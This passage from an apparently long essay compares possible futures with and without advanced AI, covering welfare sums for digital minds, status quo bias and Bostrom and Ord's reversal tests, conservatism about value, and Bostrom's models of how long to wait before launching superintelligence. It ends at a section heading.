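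Suppose we have misjudged the digital zero by 11 good life-years, so that lives we rated at 10 are really at −1. The thousand trillion digital minds would then subtract 1,000 trillion from the shared future's total. Humans add about 211 trillion, so the total would be about −789 trillion, far below the no-AI future's 70 trillion. An error that is small beside a human's 70 or 200 would therefore reverse the ranking.

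That error would be easy to make. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* says that we have only a limited understanding of what makes a life go badly apart from pain and unpleasant feelings, and asks whether this prevents us from telling reliably which lives fall below zero. It's even harder to tell for a mind whose pains, if it has any, may be unlike ours.

Lacking a common unit is a smaller problem. Suppose we know that the digital minds' lives are worth living, but not how many human good life-years one of their good life-years is worth. Broome describes an approach by the economist Amartya Sen for cases where we can weigh people's good only roughly. We allow a range of weights and call one option better than another if it comes out ahead on every weight in the range. The table below applies this to the five futures, assuming that a digital good life-year is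 worth between a thousandth of a human one and a whole one. The sums are in trillions.

| Future | Sum if digital years count fully | Sum if they count a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| No-AI | 70 | 70 |
| Shared | 10,211 | 221 |
| Replacement | 10,000 | 10 |
| Mixed | 4,000 | 4 |
| Empty | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The shared future ranks first and the empty future last under either weight. The no-AI future ranks above the replacement future if a good year of digital life is worth less than about 0.7 percent of a good year of human life, and below it if the digital year is worth more. The sum therefore gives a partial ranking, in which the shared future is better than the no-AI future, but the replacement future is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the no-AI future.

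How to set a common unit of welfare depends on what welfare is. If welfare is getting what one wants, we have to compare the strength of different minds' preferences. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) points out that standard decision theory measures a preference only against the same individual's other preferences. Multiplying all of one mind's utilities by a thousand would change none of its choices. Giving every mind equal weight would provide a common scale, but a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person.

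If welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain, the range of human experience may be a poor guide to how much welfare is possible. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, and no single meal can add as many. Engineers might build minds without this imbalance, or with pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce. Other theories of welfare count goods such as friendship and achievement, which digital minds might have in superhuman amounts.

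Even a year is an ambiguous unit, because a mind running a thousand times faster than a human could experience ten years in under four calendar days. Shulman and Bostrom think experienced time is what counts, and the table is based on the same assumption.

Forecasters have to make such assumptions too. In their expert survey, *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) told participants to consider only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. They also asked how long it would take for digital minds' combined capacity to match that of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. This question makes sense only if human and digital capacities for welfare can be measured in a common unit. Some participants thought a system could have welfare without experiences, while others thought welfare had to consist of experiences or depend on them.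 Two experts who gave the same answer may therefore have been counting different things.

Counting the minds is a separate problem. One AI system can play many roles, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that it can be hard to tell where one morally significant individual ends and another begins. If every ten digital minds in the replacement future were one mind with ten times the welfare, there would be 10¹⁴ minds with a welfare of 100 each instead of 10¹⁵ with 10 each. Total welfare would be the same, but average welfare would be ten times as high, and each digital mind would be better off than a later human in the no-AI future.

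### Whose lights

Even people who agreed on all the welfare figures would need a standard for saying which future is better. They could use the values humans hold now, or those humans would hold after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully. They could also judge each future by the values of those who would live in it. Moral realists, who believe there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, would judge by those facts.

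Present human values are the easiest to discover, and probably also to criticize. Mogensen thinks they are no doubt badly mistaken in various ways, but that starting from them might still offer the best chance of a good future. He considers two alternatives, the indifference of nature and the values of some successor species, but neither inspires much confidence.

Careful reflection could remove some of the mistakes, but two people might reflect equally carefully and reach different conclusions. Somebody also has to decide which changes of mind count as reflection. If humans in the shared future came to prefer rule by AIs after long experience of it, we might accept their judgement, though less readily if the AIs had talked them into it. Mogensen raises a similar idea about who should count as human in the far future. On this approach, it is acceptable for our descendants to become very strange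 if they do so for the right reasons.

An online disagreement in 2025 shows how these standards get mixed up. Matthew Barnett argued that the usual case for delaying AI rests on a preference for the human species. A critic replied that AIs would probably not care about what humans care about, so a universe under their control would be worse "by our lights". Barnett asked whether "our" meant his own, those of everyone alive today, or those of humanity across all generations. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see whether the argument sounded arbitrary.

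He also pointed out that the values of people now alive will disappear anyway, as later generations take over. His critics answered that our descendants will share our genes and much of our culture, so their values will be far closer to ours than an AI's. Barnett replied that future AIs won't be arbitrary strangers either, because people will train them on human data. This part of the dispute is about facts, and the table doesn't specify what the digital minds in the replacement future value. The critics' case is much stronger if those minds value nothing we would recognise.

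Several critics suspected Barnett of assuming a moral truth that AIs might discover as easily as humans. He denied it and called himself an anti-realist, someone who thinks there are no moral facts independent of what anyone values. Realists and anti-realists mean different things when they call one future better. For a realist, the replacement future could be better than the no-AI future even if every human who ever lived would hate it. An anti-realist who calls it worse is applying, or expressing, her own standards, and no further fact could show those standards to be wrong.

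Anti-realism doesn't determine which standards an anti-realist should hold. Barnett's standards combine attachment to people who already exist with impartial concern for the welfare of everyone who might come later. Some of his critics care about the continuation of human civilisation for its own sake, so they can rank the replacement future differently without disagreeing about realism. A realist might think it an objective fact that human survival is valuable. Both realists and anti-realists can use the small-improvement argument, since Chang allows that a comparison may be no more than a preference.

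Realism would matter more if a very intelligent AI told us that the replacement future was better. A realist who trusted its reasoning would have some evidence that her view was mistaken, as she would if a better mathematician disputed her proof. An anti-realist could accept correction on the facts or on what her values imply, but could also reply that she doesn't share the AI's standards.

### Approval after the fact

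Letting the inhabitants of each future judge may not produce a ranking, even if it seems more modest than imposing our own values. People in the no-AI future would probably approve of a world in which humans still do the important work. People in the shared future might see lives of 70 good years the way we see childbirth before anaesthetics. Each group would have learned to want the goods it grew up with, and if each prefers its own future, their approval can't show which is better.

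Digital minds make this worse, because their designers could choose what the minds want. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind whose preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. A thousand trillion such minds would be satisfied with the replacement future, and with almost any other. Their satisfaction might count towards their welfare on some theories, but it would be very weak evidence that anyone had chosen well.

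Disapproval is better evidence than approval. If some of the digital minds in the mixed future wished they had never existed, despite pressure to adapt, their complaint would be hard to dismiss. Existing people in the shared future would also be unusually well placed to judge, because they would have lived both with and without advanced AI. But they would be comparing centuries with it to memories of a few decades without it, and their tastes would have changed by then. The same doubt applies to people today, who have adapted to a world without advanced AI, the only one they have known.

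## Status quo bias and reasons to keep what exists

People judge advanced AI from inside a world that doesn't have it, and many of them would rather keep that world. They may have good reasons, or they may prefer it mainly because it is the one they have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate or irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, instead says that someone has the bias if she tends to prefer a state of affairs because it is the current one, whether or not the preference is a mistake. One good sign of the bias is that she would drop the preference if she learned that this wasn't the current state of affairs.

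### Portfolios, mugs and power cuts

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire of decision problems to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. In one question, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and chooses among four investments. In the neutral version, the inheritance is cash. In the others, much of it is already in one of the four investments, and switching costs almost nothing. Each student saw only one version. The table gives the percentage who chose each investment.

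| Investment | Inheritance in cash | Already in this investment | Already in another investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 32 | 39 | 29 |
| High-risk company | 18 | 28 | 21 |
| Treasury bills | 18 | 29 | 17 |
| Municipal bonds | 32 | 47 | 21 |

Every investment was most popular when the student already held it. Over the whole questionnaire, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that if a share *N* of people choose an option when nothing is the status quo, about 0.17 + 0.83*N* choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83*N* choose it when something else is. If two options would otherwise split people evenly, making one the status quo splits them about 59 to 41 in its favour. Being the status quo raises an option's share by about 0.17 − 0.17*N*, so unpopular options gain the most.

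Another of their questions is closer to the AI case because the options lie along a scale. Students acted as a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and nearby farmers. Everyone got the same information about needs, but the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, depending on the version. On average, students gave the town 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. The arbitrary precedent therefore affected their decisions considerably, although raising it by 200,000 acre-feet raised the average allocation by only 47,000.

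The students made hypothetical choices for no money. Samuelson and Zeckhauser think habit and commitment make the bias stronger in real life, and they found the same bias in Harvard employees' real choices of health plan. *Revisiting status quo bias* reports two pre-registered experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants, that repeated four of the original scenarios and found strong support for the bias in three.

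Experiments with mugs are better known but harder to interpret. In one that Bostrom and Ord describe, students received either a decorated mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar for filling in a form, and could then swap. The gifts were assigned at random, so about half the students should have wanted the other one, but about 90 percent kept what they had. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, treat such results as anomalies for economics, which usually assumes stable preferences. But Bostrom and Ord admit that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which would not be an error.

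They think fondness is a less likely explanation for the results of a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The customers were offered six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep what they had, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 percent chose to keep it, and 5.8 percent chose the reliable service.

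These findings give some reason to suspect status quo bias when people prefer the present to a future with advanced AI. They don't show that any particular critic has it, and the experiments didn't involve options that might kill everyone. The bias could also favour AI, because for an engineer whose company releases a more capable model every few months, rapid progress is the status quo and a pause would be the change.

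### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a way to check for status quo bias in arguments about making people more intelligent. They assume that the method, such as genetic engineering, would be medically safe and affordable. Critics still fear the long-term consequences, because cleverer people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord suggest asking these critics whether making everyone slightly less intelligent would be good. Nearly all of them would say no, so they must think that human intelligence is now at a level where a small change in either direction would make things worse.

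The reversal test extends this to any parameter. Suppose people think that changing a parameter in one direction would have bad consequences overall. If they think that changing it in the other direction would also be bad overall, they have to explain why no change to it could improve our position. If they can't, we have reason to suspect them of status quo bias.

The burden of proof falls on people who claim that a parameter is already at a local optimum, a value from which small moves in either direction make things worse, because such values are rare. Let *V*(*x*) be how good the consequences are when the parameter has the value *x*. A small change *d* alters *V* by about *V*′(*x*) × *d*, where *V*′(*x*) is the slope of the curve at *x*. If the slope is negative, a small increase makes things worse and a small decrease makes them better. On a smooth curve, both changes can make things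 worse only where the slope is zero, and a typical curve has few such points. It would be a coincidence if the present value were at one of them.

The coincidence sometimes has a good explanation. Evolution has probably adjusted the size of the human heart to the size of the body. The United States may be right to keep its system of measurement, even though the metric system is better, because switching would cost so much. A change may also carry a risk of losses much larger than its likely gains. Other people pass the test by welcoming the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents choosing their children's genes, and he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

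Bostrom and Ord also apply the test to the length of human life. The US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less. It acknowledged that this raised the question of whether lives were already too long, but said it wouldn't favour shortening them. Bostrom and Ord think the council needed to argue that the present maximum lifespan is the best one. Similarly, anyone who thinks existing people would be worse off living for 1,400 more years, as in the shared future, needs to explain why about 40 more is right when 10 is too few and 1,400 too many.

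### Would less machine intelligence be better?

We can apply the reversal test to AI by using the ability of the most capable machines as the parameter. Someone who thinks more capable machines would make the world worse then has to say whether less capable ones would make it better.

Some critics would gladly return to a world without chatbots, so there is no reason to suspect them of favouring the present. Others want to keep the systems that translate documents and predict the shapes of proteins, but nothing more powerful. They have to explain why the best level of machine intelligence is the one that engineers happen to have reached this year. We can also ask when they would have stopped in the past. Suppose someone thought in 2016 that the machines of that year were good enough, and thinks the same in 2026 about the current ones. Status quo bias would produce this pattern, but so could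 learning that the newer machines did less harm than she had feared.

Many opponents of advanced AI don't claim that the present is a local optimum. Yudkowsky, Soares and Aguirre all favour better specialised tools but expect disaster from particular kinds of machine that don't exist yet. On their view, outcomes could keep improving for some time before becoming sharply worse, so the test gives no reason to suspect them of status quo bias.

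AI may not be a single parameter. Aguirre distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence. Someone who wants medical software with more intelligence but agents with less autonomy could say that both "more AI" and "less AI" would be bad, because each phrase combines a change they want with one they don't. Treating the properties separately would remove the ambiguity but wouldn't show that the present is best. A local optimum would have to be a peak along all three parameters at once, which makes it even less likely that we are at one.

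Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that their reversal test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of parameter values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. Advanced AI would be a very large change. A person can consistently think that slightly better machines would be good, slightly worse ones bad, and machines that outdo humans at nearly all intellectual work terrible.

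The curve also doesn't show how hard it is to go back. A society that finds it has too little AI can build more, but in the replacement and empty futures no humans remain to undo the mistake. So even someone who is sure that the present is far from the best possible state has a reason to wait.

The test allows people to object to a change because of its risks, but Bostrom and Ord insist that uncertainty alone isn't enough. The expected losses have to be greater than the expected gains. In the running example, each existing person would gain 1,360 good life-years by moving from the no-AI future to the shared future, while each would lose 35 by moving to the empty future. Someone who opposes the gamble only for existing people's sake, and multiplies life-years by their probability, must think the empty future about 39 times as likely as the shared one. If success would only double their 40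 good life-years, the empty future would have to be only slightly more likely than success.

### The double reversal test

Opponents of a change can answer the simple test by pointing to transition costs or risk, and it is hard to tell whether bias has inflated their estimates. Bostrom and Ord designed a second test for this situation. They imagine that a chemical in the water supply will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Surely people should take the therapy. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, which will make people more intelligent than they were before it arrived. It would be absurd to poison the water to prevent this. The result will be the same as if people had taken the therapy without the chemical, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that it would be good to take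 it in that case too.

The double reversal test puts this in general terms. It applies when people think that raising a parameter and lowering it would both be bad overall. We first imagine that a natural factor threatens to move the parameter one way, and ask whether it would be good to intervene to keep it where it is. If so, we imagine that the factor is about to vanish, and ask whether it would be good to reverse the intervention. If not, there is a strong prima facie case for making the same intervention even without the natural factor. People who take the therapy preserve the present level of intelligence. When they later refuse to poison the water, they let things take their course. Both choices preserve a status quo, but together they lead to higher intelligence.

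The double reversal test can be applied to AI by supposing that a new virus cuts the number of good years existing people can expect to live from 40 to 20. Ordinary medicine fails, but a safe advanced AI could restore the lost years with treatments that it would have to keep adjusting indefinitely. Most people would presumably accept its help. Decades later the virus dies out while the treatments continue, and everybody can now expect to live for centuries. Few people would switch off the AI, or release the virus again, to return lives to their old length. Under the test, that unwillingness provides a strong prima facie case for building the AI even if the virus had never appeared.

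The argument works fairly well against someone who thinks very long lives with advanced AI would be bad in themselves, but much less well against someone who is worried about the risk. Bostrom and Ord say that a decision not to reverse the intervention already takes transition costs and risk into account. That is reasonable for a therapy assumed to be safe. But by the time the virus dies out, the AI has run for decades without killing everyone, so choosing to keep it then doesn't show that the original risk was worth taking. The virus also reduces how much people stand to lose from the original gamble. If AI leaves them with 5 good life-years, people who could expect only 20 lose 15, whereas people who could expect 40 lose 35.

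Removing an AI also differs from never building it. In the shared future, switching off the computers would kill a thousand trillion digital minds. Someone could think that terrible without thinking there had been any reason to create them. Gene therapy for existing people doesn't raise this problem, because it brings nobody into existence.

The imaginary case can still help people work out what they disagree about. Someone who would keep the AI is probably objecting to the danger of developing it. Someone who would switch it off, perhaps because she wants humans to govern themselves and do work that others need, is objecting to successful AI as well. Safer development would satisfy only the first person.

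### Doubts about the tests

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their description of the reversal test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. He thinks they overlook a way to meet that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose.

The burden is easy to overstate. If a critic of AI can't explain why the present level of machine intelligence is best, we have some reason to suspect bias but not yet a reason to think more AI would be better, since a biased person can still be right by luck. Nebel also treats the test as a useful but fallible guide, because unbiased people can fail it and biased people can pass.

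Bostrom and Ord describe a case in which the present is a local optimum. If a person has the average level of welfare in her society, making her either better off or worse off makes the society less equal, so someone who cares about equality can object to both changes. Because that concern fully explains both objections, the reversal test doesn't reveal status quo bias here.

They also defend greater intelligence with a story about a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to become as clever as modern people. The tribe couldn't have foreseen literature, music or humour, and Bostrom and Ord suggest that we may be equally unable to imagine what greater intelligence would bring us. The tribe would fairly clearly have gained longer lives, but it is much less clear that those lives would have been happier, since people in some societies without modern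 industry seem to be at least as happy as people in rich countries. The story is therefore better evidence that we can't foresee the effects of a large change than that the effects will be good.

Another objection is that distrust of change may be useful. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) challenges Bostrom and Ord's attempt to remove status quo bias, arguing that such innate inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord's remarks about evolution suggest a reply. A sweet tooth helped our ancestors when calories were scarce, but it harms people with easy access to chocolate. Evolution also favours whatever helps us reproduce, which is often different from what makes our lives go well.

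Recent history offers only limited support for the claim that people's caution is usually well calibrated. Most people are only mildly suspicious of new things, so the internet spread easily. But perhaps they should have been more suspicious of leaded petrol, which counts against the claim. Even a good record with technologies whose faults people could correct as they went along, such as the internet, would be little guide to the right amount of caution for a technology that might not allow a second attempt.

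### A bias towards the new

Bostrom and Ord mention that critics could accuse the enthusiasts of the opposite bias, in favour of novelty. The reversal test can't detect this bias, because an enthusiast who says that more machine intelligence would be good and less would be bad is being consistent, however little thought she has given to either.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's method could detect both biases. Researchers could describe the no-AI future and the shared future to two groups of people, telling one group that it already lives in the no-AI future and could move to the shared one, and telling the other the reverse. If people in both groups tended to prefer the future they supposedly had, that would be evidence of status quo bias, while a tendency to prefer the one on offer would be evidence of a bias towards novelty. The researchers would have to describe moving as equally easy and safe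 in both directions, or the answers would also reflect the difficulty or risk of the move.

Descriptions of imagined futures can also mislead people by what they leave out. People know about the present's illnesses, dull jobs and factory farms, but descriptions of utopias usually omit the quarrels and breakdowns. Bostrom and Ord suspect the opposite error with human enhancement, because people may find its dangers easier to picture than its benefits. A fair comparison would at least set the best feasible future with advanced AI against the best feasible future without it, or compare the most likely future in each case.

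### Conservatism about existing value

Some preferences for the present may not be mistakes. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers protested, and the company brought back the old drink, which soon outsold the new one three to one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser treat this as a marketing failure caused by ignoring status quo bias. But many of the customers were objecting to the loss of the old drink, and they were not wrong about how either one tasted.

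In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argues that we should be biased in favour of keeping what has value, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it. We can also value it because of its special relation to us, as a person values her grandmother's ring. Cohen adds that we must accept some things as given and not try to control everything. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains his essay, describes the bias as non-absolute, so a big enough improvement can still justify a replacement.

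Nebel illustrates the idea with the biblical story of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, along with twice as many animals as before. Job still has reason to regret what happened, because the new children don't make up for the dead ones, however wonderful they are.

For Nebel, a reason to keep something has to come from its value, although we have that reason only because the thing already exists. The bare fact that it is the status quo gives us no such reason. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, changing every sign and every driver's habits without any expense or effort. It would be odd for Parliament to refuse merely because the British drive on the left now, since driving on the left is useful but not valuable for its own sake.

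This can explain why the present might be a local optimum without any coincidence. Suppose a small step towards more machine intelligence gains benefits worth *g*, a small step back loses *g*, and a step in either direction does damage worth *k* to existing institutions and ways of life. A step forward then changes the value of the outcome by *g* − *k*, and a step back by −*g* − *k*. If *k* is larger than *g*, both steps make things worse, so the present is a local optimum wherever it happens to be. If *g* is larger, the step forward is still an improvement. Nebel accordingly says that conservatism only partially rescues people who fail the reversal test.

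Critics reply that this turns a psychological error into a principle. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, calls the view a direct theoretical embodiment of status quo bias. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, examine whether Cohen's view raises a new challenge to human enhancement. Nebel shares their suspicion that the view manifests status quo bias, but his definition leaves open whether the bias is rational, and he argues that in some cases it is. The criticism weakens the case for conservatism if our only evidence is our reluctance to replace things, since the bias would make us reluctant even if conservatism were false. The story of Job is better evidence, because few people think on reflection that his grief was a mistake.

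Some of Cohen's examples may need no conservative principle. According to *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021), people who judge acts by their outcomes can count historical significance as a source of value. An old cathedral would be worth more than a slightly more beautiful new one because of its past, so keeping it would preserve the more valuable building. The article grants that we may still seem to have a stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to create more of them. If historical significance is just another source of value, however, a conservative can weigh it against other values and might find that enough happy digital minds outweigh it.

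### Keeping humanity, and keeping people

The philosopher Johann Frick applies this kind of valuing to humanity as a whole. As Mogensen explains, Frick thinks that humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities make it valuable in itself, and that anyone who recognises this value will care whether humanity continues. This would explain why most people want humanity to last a long time but don't want as many people as possible to be alive at once.

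The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine learning that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after our own deaths, which will come at a normal age. He thinks many of our activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose much of their point. Our own lives would be no shorter, so the survival of others after us must matter to us more than we usually notice.

Frick's view counts against the replacement, mixed and empty futures, because humanity ends in all three. It doesn't count directly against the shared future, in which a trillion later humans live. Some conservatives might still object that those humans would be too different from us. Mogensen expects people who want to conserve humanity to define it by mental and physical resemblance to people today, which would exclude very strange descendants and make emulated minds a hard case.

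Suppose we rank futures by total welfare plus a bonus for humanity's survival. The no-AI future would rank above the replacement future only if the bonus were more than 140 times as large as all the welfare in the no-AI future. Few conservatives would defend a bonus that large. They would do better to question the sum, or to deny that welfare and humanity's survival belong on the same scale.

Cohen thinks conservatism conflicts with the view that we should always bring about the best outcome. Mogensen replies that conservatism could be part of an axiology if we ranked outcomes partly by how long valuable things last. He doubts, however, that it supports human survival as strongly as its defenders suggest. One difficulty is that if adding a happy life makes an outcome neither better nor worse, a large number of these neutral additions can cancel out something good, including humanity's survival.

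Mogensen also questions whether humanity is the right sort of thing to conserve. Cohen wants to keep what is valuable on the whole, and excludes unjust institutions even if they are valuable in some respects. Humanity may not be valuable on the whole if its future would contain so much suffering that a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, would prefer extinction. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, humankind's end would no longer be a special tragedy. Conservatives have another reason for doubt, because humans have destroyed so much that was worth keeping. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct at rates at least as high as those that produced the five great mass extinctions.

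New species replace old ones. The tropical rainforests that people now want to protect, for example, arose after the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous. As Mogensen notes, this is little comfort to a conservative who wanted to keep the species that died. Someone who takes as little comfort in the replacement future, whatever its digital minds are like, should, to be consistent, also regret what humans have done to other species.

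Nebel points out that a valuable thing will sometimes perish unless we depart from the status quo, so conservatism isn't a defence of the no-AI future as such. A future without advanced AI could include a war that destroys cities and libraries, or a slow decline in which languages die out and nobody repairs the cathedrals. Conservatives would have reason to prevent these losses, using advanced AI if it could help safely and other means if it couldn't.

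Conservatives also have to decide which existing things matter most. If we value people as particular individuals, the no-AI future is a great loss, because all 8 billion people alive today die within about a century. The people who replace them don't make up for the loss, just as Job's later children didn't make up for his first. In the shared future, existing people live for centuries, so a conservative about persons should prefer it. A conservative about ways of life may prefer the no-AI future, where families, trades and governments change more slowly. Cohen's thought that we must accept some things as given might also count against trying to live beyond an ordinary lifespan. But people once had to accept smallpox as given, and few conservatives regret its eradication.

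## What people alive now stand to gain or lose

The narrowest way to compare futures counts only the people who already exist. By this standard, it makes no difference whether a thousand trillion happy digital minds come after us or nobody does. Almost every view gives existing people some weight, though hardly anyone thinks they are all that matters. Many people who worry about AI are thinking mainly of themselves, their families and their friends.

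In the running example, existing people do best in the shared future and second best in the no-AI future. But aiming for the shared future always carries some chance of ending up in one of the three futures in which everyone dies early.

### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a model that has only two options, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. A launch kills everyone immediately with probability *x*, and otherwise gives people 1,400 more years on average. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

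(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97 percent, which is Bostrom's limit. If success gave people only 60 years, perhaps because nobody could stop ageing, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. The 97 percent limit therefore depends on the assumption that success would let people live far longer.

The general form of the rule also allows for life to get better as well as longer:

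*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. With a constant death rate *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so 40 years corresponds to a rate of 2.5 percent a year and 1,400 years to about 0.07 percent. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise from 97 to 98.6 percent with the long prize and from 33 to 67 percent with the short prize.

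The limit is a break-even point, at which people gain nothing on average. When readers took it for an acceptable level of risk, Bostrom replied that it is only the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, and that the model leaves out many important things.

One of them is that people may care less about the distant future. Suppose they discount it at 3 percent a year, a fairly ordinary rate, so that a year of life counts for about 3 percent less for each year they have to wait. A life with a constant death rate *m* is then worth 1/(*m* + 0.03) years. That is about 18 years for people without superintelligence and about 33 for people with it. The limit falls by more than half, from 97 percent to 44 percent, though most people would still find a risk that high appalling.

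### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, after more work on safety. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion with each year of delay, while people keep dying at the current rate until the launch.

Waiting a little longer has two effects on someone alive today. She might die before the launch and miss the long life it could have brought, but if she survives, the launch will be safer. Let *p* be the current risk of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which it is falling. Bostrom's formula implies that she should keep waiting as long as

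*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

and launch once the risk has dropped to that level. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year (from 50 to 45 to 40.5 percent, and so on), *r* is about 0.105 and the right moment comes when the risk reaches 19 percent. Because the rule names a level of risk, someone who repeats the calculation next year will arrive at the same launch date and won't put it off for ever.

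Working through the formula for several cases gives these waits, in years.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 0.6 |
| 20% | none | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | none | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety work progresses quickly and nearly useless if it progresses very slowly. If safety work achieved nothing, the threshold would again be 97 percent, and under the model an immediate launch would be the best choice even at a risk of 95 percent. Haggstrom singles out such results as evidence of recklessness.

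In the middle column, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. An immediate launch gives people 700 more years on average, and waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to 2 percent but give them only about 670 years, slightly less than an immediate launch, because more than half of them would have died in the meantime. Anyone who thinks the 30-year wait is obviously better must either reject the assumptions about mortality or care about something besides the lifespans of existing people.

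### What moves the date

Bostrom adds three complications to this model. The table, calculated from his formulas, shows their effect on two cases. In both cases, the risk falls by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Wait if the risk today is 20% | Wait if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
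| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after success | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | about 1 year | about 8.4 years |

Discounting usually delays the launch, because most of the extra centuries are far in the future while the danger is immediate. The effect can be much larger than in these two cases. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the best time to launch is immediately in the model without discounting, but after 29 years in the model with a 3 percent discount rate.

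The better life would be after a successful launch, the sooner it makes sense to launch, but this effect soon levels off. In the 50 percent case, making life ten times as good instead of twice as good cuts the wait from 6.7 years to 4.1, and making it infinitely good cuts it only to 3.6. However good that life would be, waiting makes sense as long as safety work adds more to its expected value than discounting and the risk of dying first take away. If the improvement is large enough, discounting shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

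In the last row, each extra year is worth less than the one before. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. In his main version, a life *n* times as long is worth *n*⁰·⁷⁴ times as much, so 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times. This lowers the limit in the now-or-never model from 97 to 93 percent.

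The exponent comes from research in health economics, and it's doubtful whether it can support these conclusions. Applied to the coin flip, it implies that people would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Using it here also means extending estimates about ordinary lifespans to more than a thousand years. If someone thinks no life, however long, could be worth more than three times the 40 years she expects, her limit is 67 percent even without discounting.

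### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom also divides the wait into the time until developers can build it and a deliberate pause before they deploy it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after they have built it, because researchers can then study the real system and use its abilities to help them. In his model, safety progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months of a pause and fast for the next year or so, then has diminishing returns for several years until very little is left to gain.

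In this model, the best pause often lasts a few months or a few years. If people could also control the pace of development before the pause, Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": they would often do best to speed up, so that they reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner, and then pause to make use of it.

He then lets developers test the system during the pause. At the start, they know only that its risk is at one of seven levels from 1 to 99 percent. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at the time, so a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass four out of five tests on average. The tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They still help if developers let the results determine when the pause ends, instead of setting a date in advance, and are willing to wait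 longer after a failure.

The order matters because someone who accepts only the first half of the slogan gets a race without a pause. The recommendation to speed up assumes that developers will be able to stop at the critical moment and will choose to. Bostrom says that a company's lead limits how long it can feasibly pause on its own, and he thought that lead was only a few months.

Bostrom says explicitly that none of this supports a particular policy. His models allow the launch date to be chosen, but real governments can't simply choose it. A pause could come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into secret military projects, or let computing power accumulate, so that progress is explosive when it resumes. It might also never end, which he compares to a swimmer who balks at cold water and keeps telling himself "not today". But he allows that a call for a pause might do good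 even if it fails, for instance by attracting more money to safety research.

### Wealth, health and extinction

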